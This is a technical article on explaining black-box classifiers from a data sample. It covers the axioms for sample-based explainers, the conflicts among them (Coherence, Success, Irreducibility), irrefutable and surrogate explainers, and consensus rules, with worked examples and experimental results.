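To check that a rule is sufficient, we need the classifier's output on every instance that matches it. Thirty yes/no features give more than a billion instances, so the full check is infeasible for a black box, a model that we can query but not analyse. Explainers for black boxes work from a sample instead, such as the model's training data. A sample rule for an instance $x$ is a set of literals of $x$ such that every sampled instance matching it has the same class as $x$. It is minimal if removing any literal stops it from being a sample rule.

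Sample rules are quick to compute. Cooper and Amgoud show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) that, with $m$ sampled instances and $n$ features, testing a rule takes on the order of $mn$ steps and finding a minimal one takes on the order of $mn^2$, whatever the classifier. Finding the shortest sample rule, however, is NP-hard, a result that Mencía, Béjar and colleagues credit to Rudin and Shaposhnik, among others, in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (2026). Cooper and Amgoud also found that explanations computed from a sample lose "a kind of global coherence".

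### Contradictions outside the sample

Sufficient rules for different classes always clash, but sample rules for different classes may not. Amgoud (2021), in *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, traced incorrect explanations from LIME and Anchors to this difference. An example from Amgoud's seminar concerns a model that predicts whether somebody will go hiking. The sample has seven days:

| Day | Vacation (V) | Concert (C) | Meeting (M) | Exhibition (X) | Hiking |
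|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

On these days the person has a meeting exactly when they aren't on vacation, so we can't tell from the sample which of the two affects the model's predictions. The minimal sample rules for "no" are {V = 0}, {M = 1} and {C = 1, X = 0}, and those for "yes" are {V = 1} and {M = 0}. A day with neither a vacation nor a meeting matches both {V = 0}, a rule for "no", and {M = 0}, a rule for "yes", so one of these two rules must be false for the model.

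Amgoud's 2021 remedy keeps a minimal sample rule only if it clashes with every minimal sample rule for every other class. This guarantees Coherence, but in the hiking example it removes every rule, so none of the seven days gets an explanation. {V = 0} and {M = 0} are both removed because they don't clash with each other, and the same is true of {M = 1} and {V = 1}. {C = 1, X = 0} is removed because it clashes with neither of the rules for "yes".

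A less cautious explainer could keep {V = 0} and {V = 1} and discard the rest. Every day would then have a minimal sample rule, and no two explanations would contradict each other. Keeping {M = 1} and {M = 0} instead would work equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

For some samples, even an arbitrary choice is impossible. In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) proved that no explainer that returns only minimal sample rules can satisfy both Success and Coherence. A journal article by Amgoud from the same year also contains this result.

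In experiments from 2023, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier also measured how common contradictions are. They built the whole feature space of five datasets and computed the minimal sample rules from samples of different sizes. With a quarter of the feature space, at most 0.02% of the rules on any dataset had no contradicting rule for another class. With half of it the figure was at most 3.5%, and with fifteen sixteenths it was still only 39% to 67%. A rule that no other rule contradicts can still be false, and when two rules contradict each other, one of them may be true, so they are wrong to treat these figures as the share of correct explanations.

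The cautious explainer of 2021 explained no instance in any of the five datasets. An alternative finds the largest sets of rules that don't contradict each other and returns only the rules that all these sets share. It explained between 40% and 60% of the instances. Another version, which finds the sets that cover the most instances, explained between 14% and 96% of them.

### Ten axioms for explaining from a sample

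All these explainers return minimal sample rules. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud and colleagues drop that restriction and ask which properties any explainer could have. An explainer takes a classifier $\kappa$, a sample $D$ and an instance $x$ in $D$, and returns a set of explanations $\Phi(D, x)$. It may query $\kappa$ outside the sample, but querying it thoroughly takes exponential time.

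| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The instance matches its explanations | if $R \in \Phi(D,x)$, then $R \subseteq x$ |
| Validity | No sampled instance of another class matches an explanation | if $R \in \Phi(D,x)$, $y \in D$ and $R \subseteq y$, then $\kappa(y) = \kappa(x)$ |
| Success | Every sampled instance gets an explanation | $\Phi(D,x) \neq \emptyset$ |
| Coherence | Explanations for different classes clash | if $\kappa(x) \neq \kappa(y)$, $R \in \Phi(D,x)$ and $S \in \Phi(D,y)$, then $R$ and $S$ clash |
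| Irreducibility | Dropping any literal lets in a sampled instance of another class | if $\ell \in R \in \Phi(D,x)$, some $y \in D$ has $R \setminus \{\ell\} \subseteq y$ and $\kappa(y) \neq \kappa(x)$ |
| Strong Irreducibility | Dropping any literal lets in some instance of another class | the same, with $y$ anywhere in the feature space |
| Completeness | The explainer returns every sample rule | if $R$ is a sample rule for $x$, then $R \in \Phi(D,x)$ |
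| Strong Completeness | The explainer returns every sufficient rule | if $R \subseteq x$ and $R$ is sufficient, then $R \in \Phi(D,x)$ |
| Monotonicity | Explanations survive when the sample grows | if $D \subseteq D'$, then $\Phi(D,x) \subseteq \Phi(D',x)$ |
| Counter-Monotonicity | A larger sample never adds explanations | if $D \subseteq D'$, then $\Phi(D',x) \subseteq \Phi(D,x)$ |

Despite their names, the two "strong" axioms are weaker than the plain ones. Every sufficient rule is a sample rule, so an explainer that returns every sample rule also returns every sufficient rule. Similarly, if dropping a literal makes a rule cover a sampled instance of another class, that instance is also in the feature space. Strong Irreducibility corresponds to the 2022 Irreducibility axiom, which applied to the whole feature space.

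Together, Feasibility and Validity require every explanation to be a sample rule. Amgoud and colleagues treat these two axioms as mandatory and study which of the others are compatible with them.

### The main conflict in three instances

Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility cannot all hold. The proof needs only two features and a sample of three instances:

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Class |
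|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an explainer satisfies all four axioms. Feasibility, Success and Coherence imply Validity, by the same argument that showed explanations of classes are sufficient. Every explanation is therefore a sample rule.

1. By Success, the instance (0,1) has an explanation. By Feasibility, this is the empty set, {f1 = 0}, {f2 = 1} or the whole instance.
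2. Validity excludes the empty set and {f1 = 0}, because (0,0) matches both and has class 2.
3. Irreducibility excludes the whole instance. If we drop f1 = 0, the remaining rule {f2 = 1} matches no sampled instance of another class.
4. The explanation must therefore be {f2 = 1}. By the same steps with the features exchanged, the explanation of (1,0) must be {f1 = 1}.
5. These two rules don't clash, because the unseen instance (1,1) matches both. This violates Coherence.

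The third instance, (0,0), rules out the alternatives. Without it, the explainer could use {f1 = 0} for the first instance and {f1 = 1} for the second, as with the two vacation rules for hiking.

Three classes keep the example small, but the conflict also arises with two. Suppose there are three features, (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) have class A, and (0,1,1) and (0,0,0) have class B. Every sample rule for (1,0,0) must contain f1 = 1, because (0,0,0) differs from it only in f1, and {f1 = 1} is enough. Every sample rule for (0,1,1) must contain f2 = 1, because (0,0,1) differs from it only in f2, and {f2 = 1} is enough. The only minimal rules for these two instances are therefore {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1}, which clash because (1,1,0) satisfies both and they give it different classes.

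The conflict disappears if the sample is the whole feature space. In the three-class example, (1,1) would then be in the sample, and its class would invalidate at least one of the two short rules.

### The other conflicts

The conflict just proved is the first of five minimal conflicts listed by Amgoud and colleagues. A minimal conflict is a set of incompatible axioms that becomes compatible if we remove any one axiom other than Feasibility or Validity, which Amgoud and colleagues always keep.

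The second is between Feasibility, Coherence and Completeness. In the three-instance sample, Completeness requires {f2 = 1} for (0,1) and {f1 = 1} for (1,0), and Coherence forbids returning both. This argument does not use Feasibility.

Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness conflict whenever an instance contains a superfluous literal. Strong Completeness requires the explainer to return the whole instance, because a whole instance is always a sufficient rule, but Strong Irreducibility forbids returning a rule with a superfluous literal.

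The last two conflicts are that Feasibility, Validity, Success and Irreducibility together are incompatible with Monotonicity, and also with Counter-Monotonicity. The proof of both starts with a sample in which (0,0) has class 0 and (0,1) has class 1. The only explanation of (0,0) that the four axioms allow is {f2 = 0}. If (1,0) is then added with class 1, it matches {f2 = 0}, so that rule is no longer valid, and the only explanation of (0,0) they allow is now the whole instance. The larger sample has removed one explanation, which violates Monotonicity, and added another, which violates Counter-Monotonicity.

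According to their theorem, these five are the only minimal conflicts among sets that include Feasibility and Validity. The same two samples show that Validity, Completeness and Monotonicity form a sixth. Completeness requires {f2 = 0} as an explanation of (0,0) in the smaller sample. Monotonicity requires the explainer to keep it when (1,0) is added, but Validity forbids keeping it. This set contains none of the other five conflicts, even if we add every axiom that follows from it.

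The missing conflict doesn't affect their list of the largest sets of axioms that can hold together. There are five such sets, all of which include Feasibility and Validity:

| Other axioms in the set | An explainer that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Success, Completeness, Strong Completeness, Counter-Monotonicity | Returns all sample rules |
| Success, Irreducibility, Strong Irreducibility | Returns all minimal sample rules |
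| Success, Coherence, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity, Strong Completeness | Returns all sufficient rules |
| Success, Coherence, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity, Strong Irreducibility | Returns all minimal sufficient rules |
| Coherence, Irreducibility, Strong Irreducibility, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | Returns nothing |

The third and fourth explainers satisfy both Success and Coherence by searching the whole feature space instead of the sample. Their answers don't depend on the sample, so they automatically satisfy both monotonicity axioms, but nobody can run them on a large black box. The first two explainers need only the sample, but they violate Coherence. According to Amgoud and colleagues, no existing explainer worked from the sample and satisfied both Success and Coherence.

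### Envelopes

Their construction starts from a set of rules for the whole sample. An envelope is a set of rules that meets three conditions:

- every rule in it is a sample rule for some sampled instance;
- any two of its rules that belong to different classes clash;
- every sampled instance matches at least one of its rules.

Every sample has an envelope, because we can use the sampled instances as rules. Two different instances always clash, since they differ on some feature.

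Most samples have many envelopes. For example, suppose a sample contains (0,0) with class 0 and (0,1) with class 1. The sample rules for the first instance are {f2 = 0} and the whole instance, and those for the second are {f2 = 1} and the whole instance. No instance can satisfy rules for both classes, so any choice of at least one rule for each instance gives an envelope. Each instance allows three choices, so there are nine envelopes. Amgoud and colleagues list only five, leaving out the four that contain three rules.

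They then define a coherent explainer. Let $X$ be the set of explanations that an explainer returns for the instances in the sample. The explainer is coherent if $X$ is always an envelope and every instance gets all the rules in $X$ that it matches. Their Theorem 13 states that an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success and Coherence if and only if it is a coherent explainer in this sense.

One direction of the theorem is wrong as printed. Take a sample in which (0,0) and (1,0) have class 0 and (1,1) has class 1, and an explainer that returns

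- {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} for (0,0),
- {f2 = 0} for (1,0),
- {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} for (1,1).

For every other question, the explainer returns the whole instance. Each instance gets an explanation that it matches, and both explanations for class 0 clash with the one for class 1 on f2, so the three axioms hold. But (0,0) also matches {f2 = 0}, which the explainer returns only for (1,0), and the definition requires it to return that rule for (0,0) as well. The published proof shows that $X$ is an envelope but doesn't cover this requirement.

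The gap matters because much existing software returns one rule per instance. At the college, an explainer could give Greg only {E = 1, F = 0} and give another applicant {E = 1, W = 1}, which Greg also matches. The printed definition excludes this explainer, even though both rules are sufficient and no contradiction can arise.

A small change repairs the theorem. We require each instance to get at least one rule from the envelope and to match every rule it gets, but we no longer require it to get all the matching rules. If an explainer satisfies the three axioms, its explanations form an envelope, and Success and Feasibility ensure that it meets this requirement. Conversely, an explainer that chooses rules this way satisfies Success and Feasibility directly, and it satisfies Coherence because rules for different classes in an envelope clash. The paper's other results on coherent explainers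 still hold, including the result that they all violate Irreducibility and Completeness.

### Trivial, irrefutable and surrogate explainers

Different envelopes give different coherent explainers. The trivial explainer uses the sample itself as its envelope and explains every instance by repeating that instance. Amgoud and colleagues call it "definitely not useful for users", although it needs no computation and satisfies six of the ten axioms: Feasibility, Validity, Success, Coherence, Monotonicity and Counter-Monotonicity.

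The irrefutable explainer returns every sample rule that clashes with all the sample rules for other classes. It applies the cautious idea of 2021 to all sample rules instead of only the minimal ones. This restores Success, because a whole instance is always among the rules it returns. If a rule for another class didn't clash with the instance, the instance would match that rule, so the rule wouldn't be valid on the sample.

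Suppose the sample gives (0,0) and (1,0) class 0 and (1,1) class 1. The irrefutable explainer discards the rules {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 1} because both would apply to (0,1) but give it different classes. It returns {f2 = 0} and the whole instance for each of the first two instances, but only the whole instance for (1,1). This seems too cautious, because {f2 = 0} and {f2 = 1} would explain all three instances without contradiction. The explainer discards {f2 = 1} only because it conflicts with {f1 = 0}, which is unnecessary because {f2 = 0} already explains (0,0).

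There can be exponentially many sample rules, but we can test whether a rule $R$ is irrefutable without listing them. For each sampled instance $y$ of another class, we remove the literals that clash with $R$ and check whether the rest is a sample rule for $y$. If so, the rest contradicts $R$. Otherwise no sample rule for $y$ contradicts $R$, because such a rule would be part of the rest, and adding literals of $y$ to a sample rule for $y$ gives another sample rule. The test makes at most $m$ checks of about $mn$ steps each, so it takes about $m^2n$ steps. Amgoud and colleagues give the looser bound $m^2n^2$. The single pass that found a minimal rule for Greg also finds a minimal irrefutable rule, with $n$ tests.

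The surrogate explainer avoids comparing rules by first building a second classifier, the surrogate, that is easy to explain and gives the same class as the original on every sampled instance. A decision tree works because a tree with at most $m - 1$ tests can always separate $m$ different instances. When every feature has two values, standard algorithms build one in about $n^2m$ steps. The explainer then returns the tree's sufficient rules, computed over the whole feature space. These rules satisfy Coherence because they are all sufficient rules of one classifier, and they are valid on the sample because the tree and the original classifier agree there.

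The irrefutable and surrogate explainers both satisfy Feasibility, Validity, Success and Coherence, and violate the other six axioms. The trivial explainer therefore satisfies more axioms than either.

### An antelope and a crow

Amgoud and colleagues compare the explainers on the zoo dataset, which describes 101 animals by 16 features and sorts them into seven classes, such as mammals and birds. They assume a classifier that classifies all 101 correctly. Every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal, so {milk = 1} is a minimal sample rule for the antelope. Every animal with feathers is a bird, so {feathers = 1} is one for the crow. The two conditions are compatible, because a feathered animal that gives milk would match both, although the dataset contains no such animal.

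The irrefutable explainer removes the contradiction by making the rules longer. One minimal irrefutable rule reported for the antelope contains 14 of the 16 features, including that the antelope has a tail, isn't venomous and doesn't fly. It leaves out only whether the animal has fins and whether it is domestic.

Irrefutable rules get this long because each one has to clash with every sample rule for every other class. For example, {feathers = 1} is a sample rule for birds and has only one literal, so the antelope's rule can clash with it only by containing feathers = 0. The sample is so small that it also allows a great many other rules. Mencía and colleagues count 59 distinct rows in the dataset. With 15 yes/no features and one feature with six values, the feature space has 196,608 instances, so the sample covers about 0.03% of it.

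For the surrogate, Amgoud and colleagues used ID3, a standard algorithm that places the most informative test first. The resulting tree classifies all 101 animals correctly. It first tests whether the animal gives milk and, if so, classifies it as a mammal with no further tests. The antelope's only minimal explanation is therefore {milk = 1}, while the crow's is {milk = 0, feathers = 1}. No animal can satisfy both, because they require different values of milk. On the sample, milk = 0 is unnecessary for the crow, so Irreducibility fails, but only by one literal.

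The short explanation depends on a guess. Because the tree tests milk first, it classifies a feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal, although no data support this. A tree that tested feathers first and milk second would fit the sample just as well but classify that animal as a bird. The explanations would then be {feathers = 1} for the crow and {feathers = 0, milk = 1} for the antelope. The original classifier might put such an animal in either class or in a third one.

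### Coherence and truth

A set of rules can be coherent without being true of the classifier. The simplest example is a classifier with two features that gives class 0 when they are equal and class 1 when they differ:

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Class | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

For (0,0), the irrefutable explainer returns {f2 = 0} and the whole instance. No sample rule for class 1 contradicts {f2 = 0}, but a single query to the classifier would refute it, because the unseen instance (1,0) matches the rule and has class 1. The rule {f2 = 1}, which the explainer returns for (0,1), is also false at (1,1). "Irrefutable" therefore means only that no other rule from the same sample contradicts the explanation.

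The irrefutable explainer can also discard a true rule because it conflicts with a false one. In the sample where (0,0) and (1,0) have class 0 and (1,1) has class 1, suppose the unseen instance (0,1) has class 1. Then {f2 = 1} is a sufficient rule and {f1 = 0} isn't. The explainer drops both because the sample doesn't determine which is false. An explainer that returns all sample rules would include every true one, along with false ones.

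Coherence guarantees that for every envelope there is some classifier that fits the sample and for which all the rules in the envelope are sufficient, as Amgoud and colleagues prove. This classifier gives each instance that matches a rule in the envelope the class of that rule, and gives any class to the others. No instance gets two classes, because none can match rules for different classes. The converse holds too, since the sufficient rules of a single classifier never contradict each other. A coherent set of explanations thus describes one possible classifier, which agrees with the real one on the data but may disagree with it everywhere else.

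In the example above, four classifiers with classes 0 and 1 fit the two sampled instances, one for each way of assigning classes to the other two instances. The rule {f2 = 0} is sufficient for two of these classifiers, but not for the real one. Mencía and colleagues prove that we can be certain a sample rule is true without further queries only if the sample already contains every instance that matches it.

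### The case for giving up Irreducibility

Success, Coherence and Irreducibility cannot all hold for explanations that match their instances, so the designer of a sample-based explainer has to give up one. Amgoud and colleagues would keep Success because legislators want people to have a right to an explanation. They cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They would also keep Coherence because explanations should not be erroneous. They therefore give up Irreducibility and accept explanations that contain unnecessary information. For the same reasons, they give up Completeness.

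Their argument for Coherence is weaker than it looks, because a coherent explainer may make as many mistakes as an incoherent one. If two explanations contradict each other, at least one is false, so an incoherent explainer certainly makes mistakes. But in the example with equal and different features, the explanations {f2 = 0} and {f2 = 1} are both false, and they still satisfy Coherence.

The same example gives a better argument against Irreducibility by showing that a literal that looks superfluous on the sample may be necessary over the whole feature space. The only minimal sufficient rule for (0,0) is the whole instance, because changing either feature changes the class. Irreducibility rules out this true explanation, so an explainer that returns any sample rule must return {f2 = 0}, which is false.

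Avoiding contradictions can make explanations nearly as long as the instance, or make them depend on guesses about unseen instances. Mencía and colleagues list both as shortcomings of the 2024 explainers, along with computation time. Success and Coherence also do not rule out useless answers, because the trivial explainer satisfies both. For example, a bank could comply by giving every rejected applicant a copy of their own application as the explanation. Irreducibility would rule this out whenever a shorter rule fits the data.

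One could also give up Coherence. The rules {milk = 1} and {feathers = 1} are short and easy to understand, and they contradict each other only on an animal with both milk and feathers, which doesn't exist. If the classifier will never be given such an animal, keeping both rules does no harm. But the sample alone can't establish this, because a combination missing from it may be impossible or just rare. Amgoud and colleagues suggest that adding constraints on the inputs might resolve such conflicts. They leave open how to build a fast, coherent explainer that recovers as many of the true rules as possible.

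## Rules that stay valid when data are added

A single new instance can refute a rule computed from a sample. The Monotonicity axiom prevents this by requiring that explanations computed from a sample are kept when the sample grows. Among the explainers from 2024 that use only the sample and always return an explanation, only the trivial one, which repeats the whole instance, satisfies Monotonicity. In 2026, Mencía and colleagues found an explainer that satisfies the axiom and can still leave features out. It builds its rules by consensus, an operation from Blake and Quine's work on prime implicants.

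### Merging rules by consensus

Consensus combines rules for the same class into a new rule that doesn't mention one of their features. For a yes/no feature, it takes two rules, one for each value, drops the opposite literals and joins the remaining ones. The lender's rules for Approve included {A = 1, B = 1} (over 25 with a good credit record) and {A = 0, C = 1} (not over 25, with a guarantor). Their consensus on age is {B = 1, C = 1}. This new rule is sufficient because an applicant with a good record and a guarantor matches the first rule if they are over 25 and the second if they aren't.

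A feature with more values needs one rule per value. Suppose feature $f_4$ has the values 1, 2 and 3, and these three rules are sufficient for the same class:

- {f1 = 1, f4 = 1}
- {f2 = 1, f4 = 2}
- {f3 = 2, f4 = 3}

Their consensus on f4 is {f1 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 2}. Nothing would follow from the first two rules alone, because an instance might have f4 = 3. The consensus also must not give any feature two values, since no instance would match it.

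Mencía and colleagues start from the sampled instances, each of which is a sufficient rule for its own class. They apply consensus repeatedly, to these rules and to the rules it produces, until no new rules appear. The consensus rules are the initial instances and all the rules produced this way, and the explanations of an instance are the consensus rules that it matches.

Their example has three yes/no features and six sampled instances:

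| Instance | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For class 0, consensus gives three new rules:

- Instances 1 and 2 differ only on $f_3$, which gives {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}.
- Instances 1 and 4 differ only on $f_1$, which gives {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}.
- Instances 2 and 3 differ only on $f_2$, which gives {f1 = 0, f3 = 1}.

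The consensus of the last two rules on $f_3$ is {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} again, so the process stops. Instances 5 and 6 differ on two features, so the only consensus rules for class 1 are the two whole instances.

Instance 1 therefore has three explanations: itself, {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} and {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}. Its minimal sample rules are {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}. No sampled instance contradicts {f1 = 0}, but consensus can't produce it, so it appears only in the second list. It also matches the unseen instance (0,1,0), whose class is unknown.

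### Why only these rules are safe

The example illustrates the paper's key lemma, which is that a sample rule $R$ for class $c$ is a consensus rule if and only if every instance that matches $R$ is already in the sample with class $c$.

One direction follows the rules as they are built. A whole sampled instance matches only itself, so the condition holds at the start. Now suppose it holds for some rules, and let $R$ be their consensus on feature $i$. An instance that matches $R$ has some value on $i$, so it also matches the original rule for that value. It is therefore in the sample with class $c$. (The published proof states that $R$ matches exactly the instances that the original rules match between them. It can match fewer, as in the last consensus of the example, but the proof needs only that it matches no others.)

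For the other direction, suppose that every instance matching $R$ is in the sample with class $c$. Take each of these instances as a rule, and pick a feature that $R$ doesn't mention. The instances fall into groups that agree on all other features, and each group contains every value of this feature, so consensus removes the feature. Repeating this for the remaining features that $R$ doesn't mention leaves $R$.

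By the main theorems, consensus rules are the only sample rules that are certain to remain valid when data are added, and the only ones certain to be true of the classifier. If a sample rule $R$ is not a consensus rule, the sample lacks some instance $u$ that matches $R$, and nothing in the sample determines the class of $u$. If that class is not the one $R$ predicts, $R$ is false of the classifier and stops being a sample rule once $u$ is added to the sample. If $R$ is a consensus rule, there is no such $u$, so no new data can refute $R$.

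Other rules may be true. If the classifier gives (0,1,0) class 0, then {f1 = 0} is sufficient and no added instance can refute it, but someone with only the six instances can't know this. An explainer that searches the whole feature space can return {f1 = 0} in that case and still satisfy Monotonicity. An explainer that uses only the sample has to give the same answer whichever class (0,1,0) has, and {f1 = 0} is false if that class is not 0.

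The explainer that returns all consensus rules of an instance also satisfies Feasibility, Validity, Success and Coherence. Success holds because the explainer always returns the whole instance as one of its explanations, and Coherence holds because true rules for different classes always conflict. Every consensus rule is also irrefutable in the sense of Amgoud and colleagues, which means that no sample rule for another class contradicts it. Irreducibility fails, as it must for any sample-based explainer that satisfies the other axioms. The rule {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} for instance 1, for example, contains a literal that looks superfluous on the sample.

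### Two meanings of Monotonicity

Mencía and colleagues define Monotonicity with two clauses that they treat as equivalent. The first requires a rule returned for a sample to remain a sample rule when data are added to the sample. The second is the formula of Amgoud and colleagues, $\Phi(D,x) \subseteq \Phi(D',x)$ whenever $D \subseteq D'$, which requires the explainer to keep returning the rule.

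An explainer that returns only the smallest consensus rules can satisfy the first clause but violate the second. For instance 1, it returns {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} and {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}. Suppose we then query the classifier on (0,1,0) and get class 0. The sample now contains all four instances with f1 = 0, all with class 0, so {f1 = 0} becomes a consensus rule. Because this rule has only one literal, the explainer returns it and drops the two longer ones. The dropped rules are still true, so the first clause holds, but the second is violated because the explainer no longer returns them.

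An explainer that sees only the sample satisfies the first clause if and only if all its explanations are consensus rules. The second clause also requires this, provided that explanations are valid, and it further restricts which consensus rules an explainer may choose. Returning all of them satisfies the second clause, but returning only the smallest does not, even though a user would probably prefer that and few people would object to an explanation being replaced by a shorter one that is also certain to be true.

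The explainer that returns all consensus rules violates Counter-Monotonicity, because a larger sample can add explanations. This is hard to regard as a defect. An explainer that uses only the sample and satisfies Feasibility, Validity and both monotonicity axioms can return only the whole instance, however much data it gets. Its output for $x$ can't change as the sample grows, so it must be the same as for a sample that contains only $x$, and the only consensus rule for that sample is $x$ itself.

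### Counting matches

The lemma gives a simple test for consensus rules. Count the sampled instances that match $R$ and have class $c$, and compare the result with the number of instances in the feature space that match $R$:

$$\left|\{y \in D : R \subseteq y,\ \kappa(y) = c\}\right| = \prod_{i \text{ not in } R} |D_i|,$$

where $D$ is the sample and $|D_i|$ is the number of values of feature $i$. In the example, {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} leaves out one yes/no feature and needs two matches, which it has. {f1 = 0} leaves out two and needs four matches, but has only three.

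With $m$ sampled instances and $n$ features, the test takes on the order of $mn$ steps. A single pass that tries to drop each literal in turn finds a minimal consensus rule in about $mn^2$ steps, the same as for an ordinary minimal sample rule.

It is also easy to list all the consensus rules of an instance $x$. If $R$ is one of them, the sample contains every instance that matches $R$, including one that differs from $x$ on every feature outside $R$. That instance agrees with $x$ exactly on the features in $R$. So we can go through the sampled instances with the same class as $x$, note which literals each shares with $x$, and apply the counting test to that set. For instance 1 this gives four candidates:

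| Compared with | Shared literals | Matches found / needed | Consensus rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | f1 = 0, f2 = 0, f3 = 0 | 1 / 1 | yes |
| Instance 2 | f1 = 0, f2 = 0 | 2 / 2 | yes |
| Instance 3 | f1 = 0 | 3 / 4 | no |
| Instance 4 | f2 = 0, f3 = 0 | 2 / 2 | yes |

An instance has at most as many consensus rules as the sample has instances. Listing all the rules takes about $m^2n$ steps, and the smallest ones can then be picked from the list.

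Finding the smallest ordinary sample rule is NP-hard. Each literal of $x$ excludes some of the sampled instances of other classes, and excluding all of them with as few literals as possible is the minimum set cover problem. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly in every case, but it may still be manageable in practice. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, build their rules by solving set cover problems and report finding short explanations of credit-risk models within seconds.

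The search for consensus rules is fast partly because there are so few of them. A rule that leaves out $k$ yes/no features needs $2^k$ sampled instances, so a sample of a million instances can never give a rule that leaves out more than 19 features. A running time polynomial in the sample size is less impressive if short rules require an exponentially large sample.

### Finding necessary features with a few queries

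Listing all the minimal sufficient rules of an instance can take exponential time. If we can query the classifier, we can find the necessary features, those that appear in every such rule, without listing the rules. A feature is necessary if and only if changing that feature alone can change the class.

To see why, suppose that changing feature $i$ changes the class of $x$. A sufficient rule for $x$ can't match both the original and the changed instance, because they have different classes, so every sufficient rule for $x$ must mention $i$. Conversely, suppose no value of $i$ changes the class. Then $x$ and its variants have a consensus that contains every literal of $x$ except the one on $i$. This rule is sufficient, so it contains a minimal sufficient rule that doesn't mention $i$.

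Testing whether a yes/no feature is necessary takes one query, and testing a feature with $v$ values takes at most $v - 1$. The college example needs four queries per applicant. Susan would be denied if she had failed the exam or had a low grade average, but not if we changed either of the other two features, so her necessary features are E and GPA. Greg's only necessary feature is E, since changing any other single feature doesn't affect his result.

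For features with few values, Mencía and colleagues overstate the contrast between this test and checking necessity by reasoning about the model itself, which is NP-hard. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, had already proved the same equivalence and concluded that the check is easy for any model that is quick to evaluate, including neural networks. An earlier form of the test, in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), checks whether all the other features together form a sufficient rule. We can't try every value of a numerical feature that has infinitely many. If the model is a decision tree, however, its thresholds for the feature divide the possible values into finitely many intervals, and trying one value from each is enough (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025).

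It is harder to determine whether a feature is relevant to the decision, meaning that it appears in at least one minimal sufficient rule of the instance. Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class.

A sample is enough to answer some of these questions without queries. Mencía and colleagues explain the instance (0,0,0,0), which has class 0, using a sample that also contains (0,0,1,0), with class 0, and (0,1,1,0) and (1,0,0,0), both with class 1.

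- The first two instances give the consensus rule {f1 = 0, f2 = 0, f4 = 0}, so $f_3$ is not necessary.
- (1,0,0,0) differs from the explained instance only on $f_1$ and has another class, so $f_1$ is necessary.
- (0,1,1,0) also has another class, and it differs on $f_2$ and $f_3$. Any minimal sufficient rule contained in the consensus rule has to exclude it, and can do so only with f2 = 0. So $f_2$ is relevant.

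The sample doesn't show whether $f_2$ or $f_4$ is necessary, but a query on (0,1,0,0) and another on (0,0,0,1) would. It also doesn't show whether $f_3$ and $f_4$ are relevant.

### Rule length in the experiments

Mencía and colleagues computed all consensus rules for three standard datasets. They used the classes in the data as the classifier's outputs instead of training one. The zoo dataset describes animals. The kr-vs-kp dataset describes chess positions, and the task is to predict whether a player wins. In the car dataset, each car has one of four ratings, and every possible combination of feature values appears.

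| | zoo | kr-vs-kp | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Consensus rules per instance, average | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Literals in an instance's smallest rule, average | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
| Literals in the smallest rule of all | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Instances with a feature shown to be necessary | 6.78% | 32.04% | 75.98% |
| Instances with a feature shown not to be necessary | 72.88% | 93.55% | 99.65% |
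| Instances with a feature shown to be relevant but not shown to be necessary | 3.39% | 27.60% | 24.02% |
| Seconds per instance, average | 0.0005 | 2.13 | 0.22 |

For 16 of the 59 animals, the only consensus rule is the whole instance. On kr-vs-kp, even the smallest rule for a position leaves out only two or three features on average. The car rules are short because the sample is the whole feature space, so the consensus rules are the sufficient rules. The sample-based tests correctly identified every necessary and every relevant feature in the car data.

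The paper cites the difference between zoo and kr-vs-kp as evidence that explanations become more succinct as samples grow. The smallest rules leave out more features on average in kr-vs-kp (2.32) than in zoo (1.02), but in both datasets they contain about 94% of the features. The datasets also describe different problems, and the larger sample covers far less of its feature space, about one instance in 21 million.

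In a second experiment, Mencía and colleagues tested the effect of sample size directly. They used car and two smaller datasets, mux6 and corral, which each contain all 64 combinations of six yes/no features. They drew 5% of the instances at random and explained these same instances from samples that grew in steps of 5% until they contained the whole dataset. The average size of the smallest rule fell throughout, fairly steadily on mux6 and corral, but with most of the drop near the end on car.

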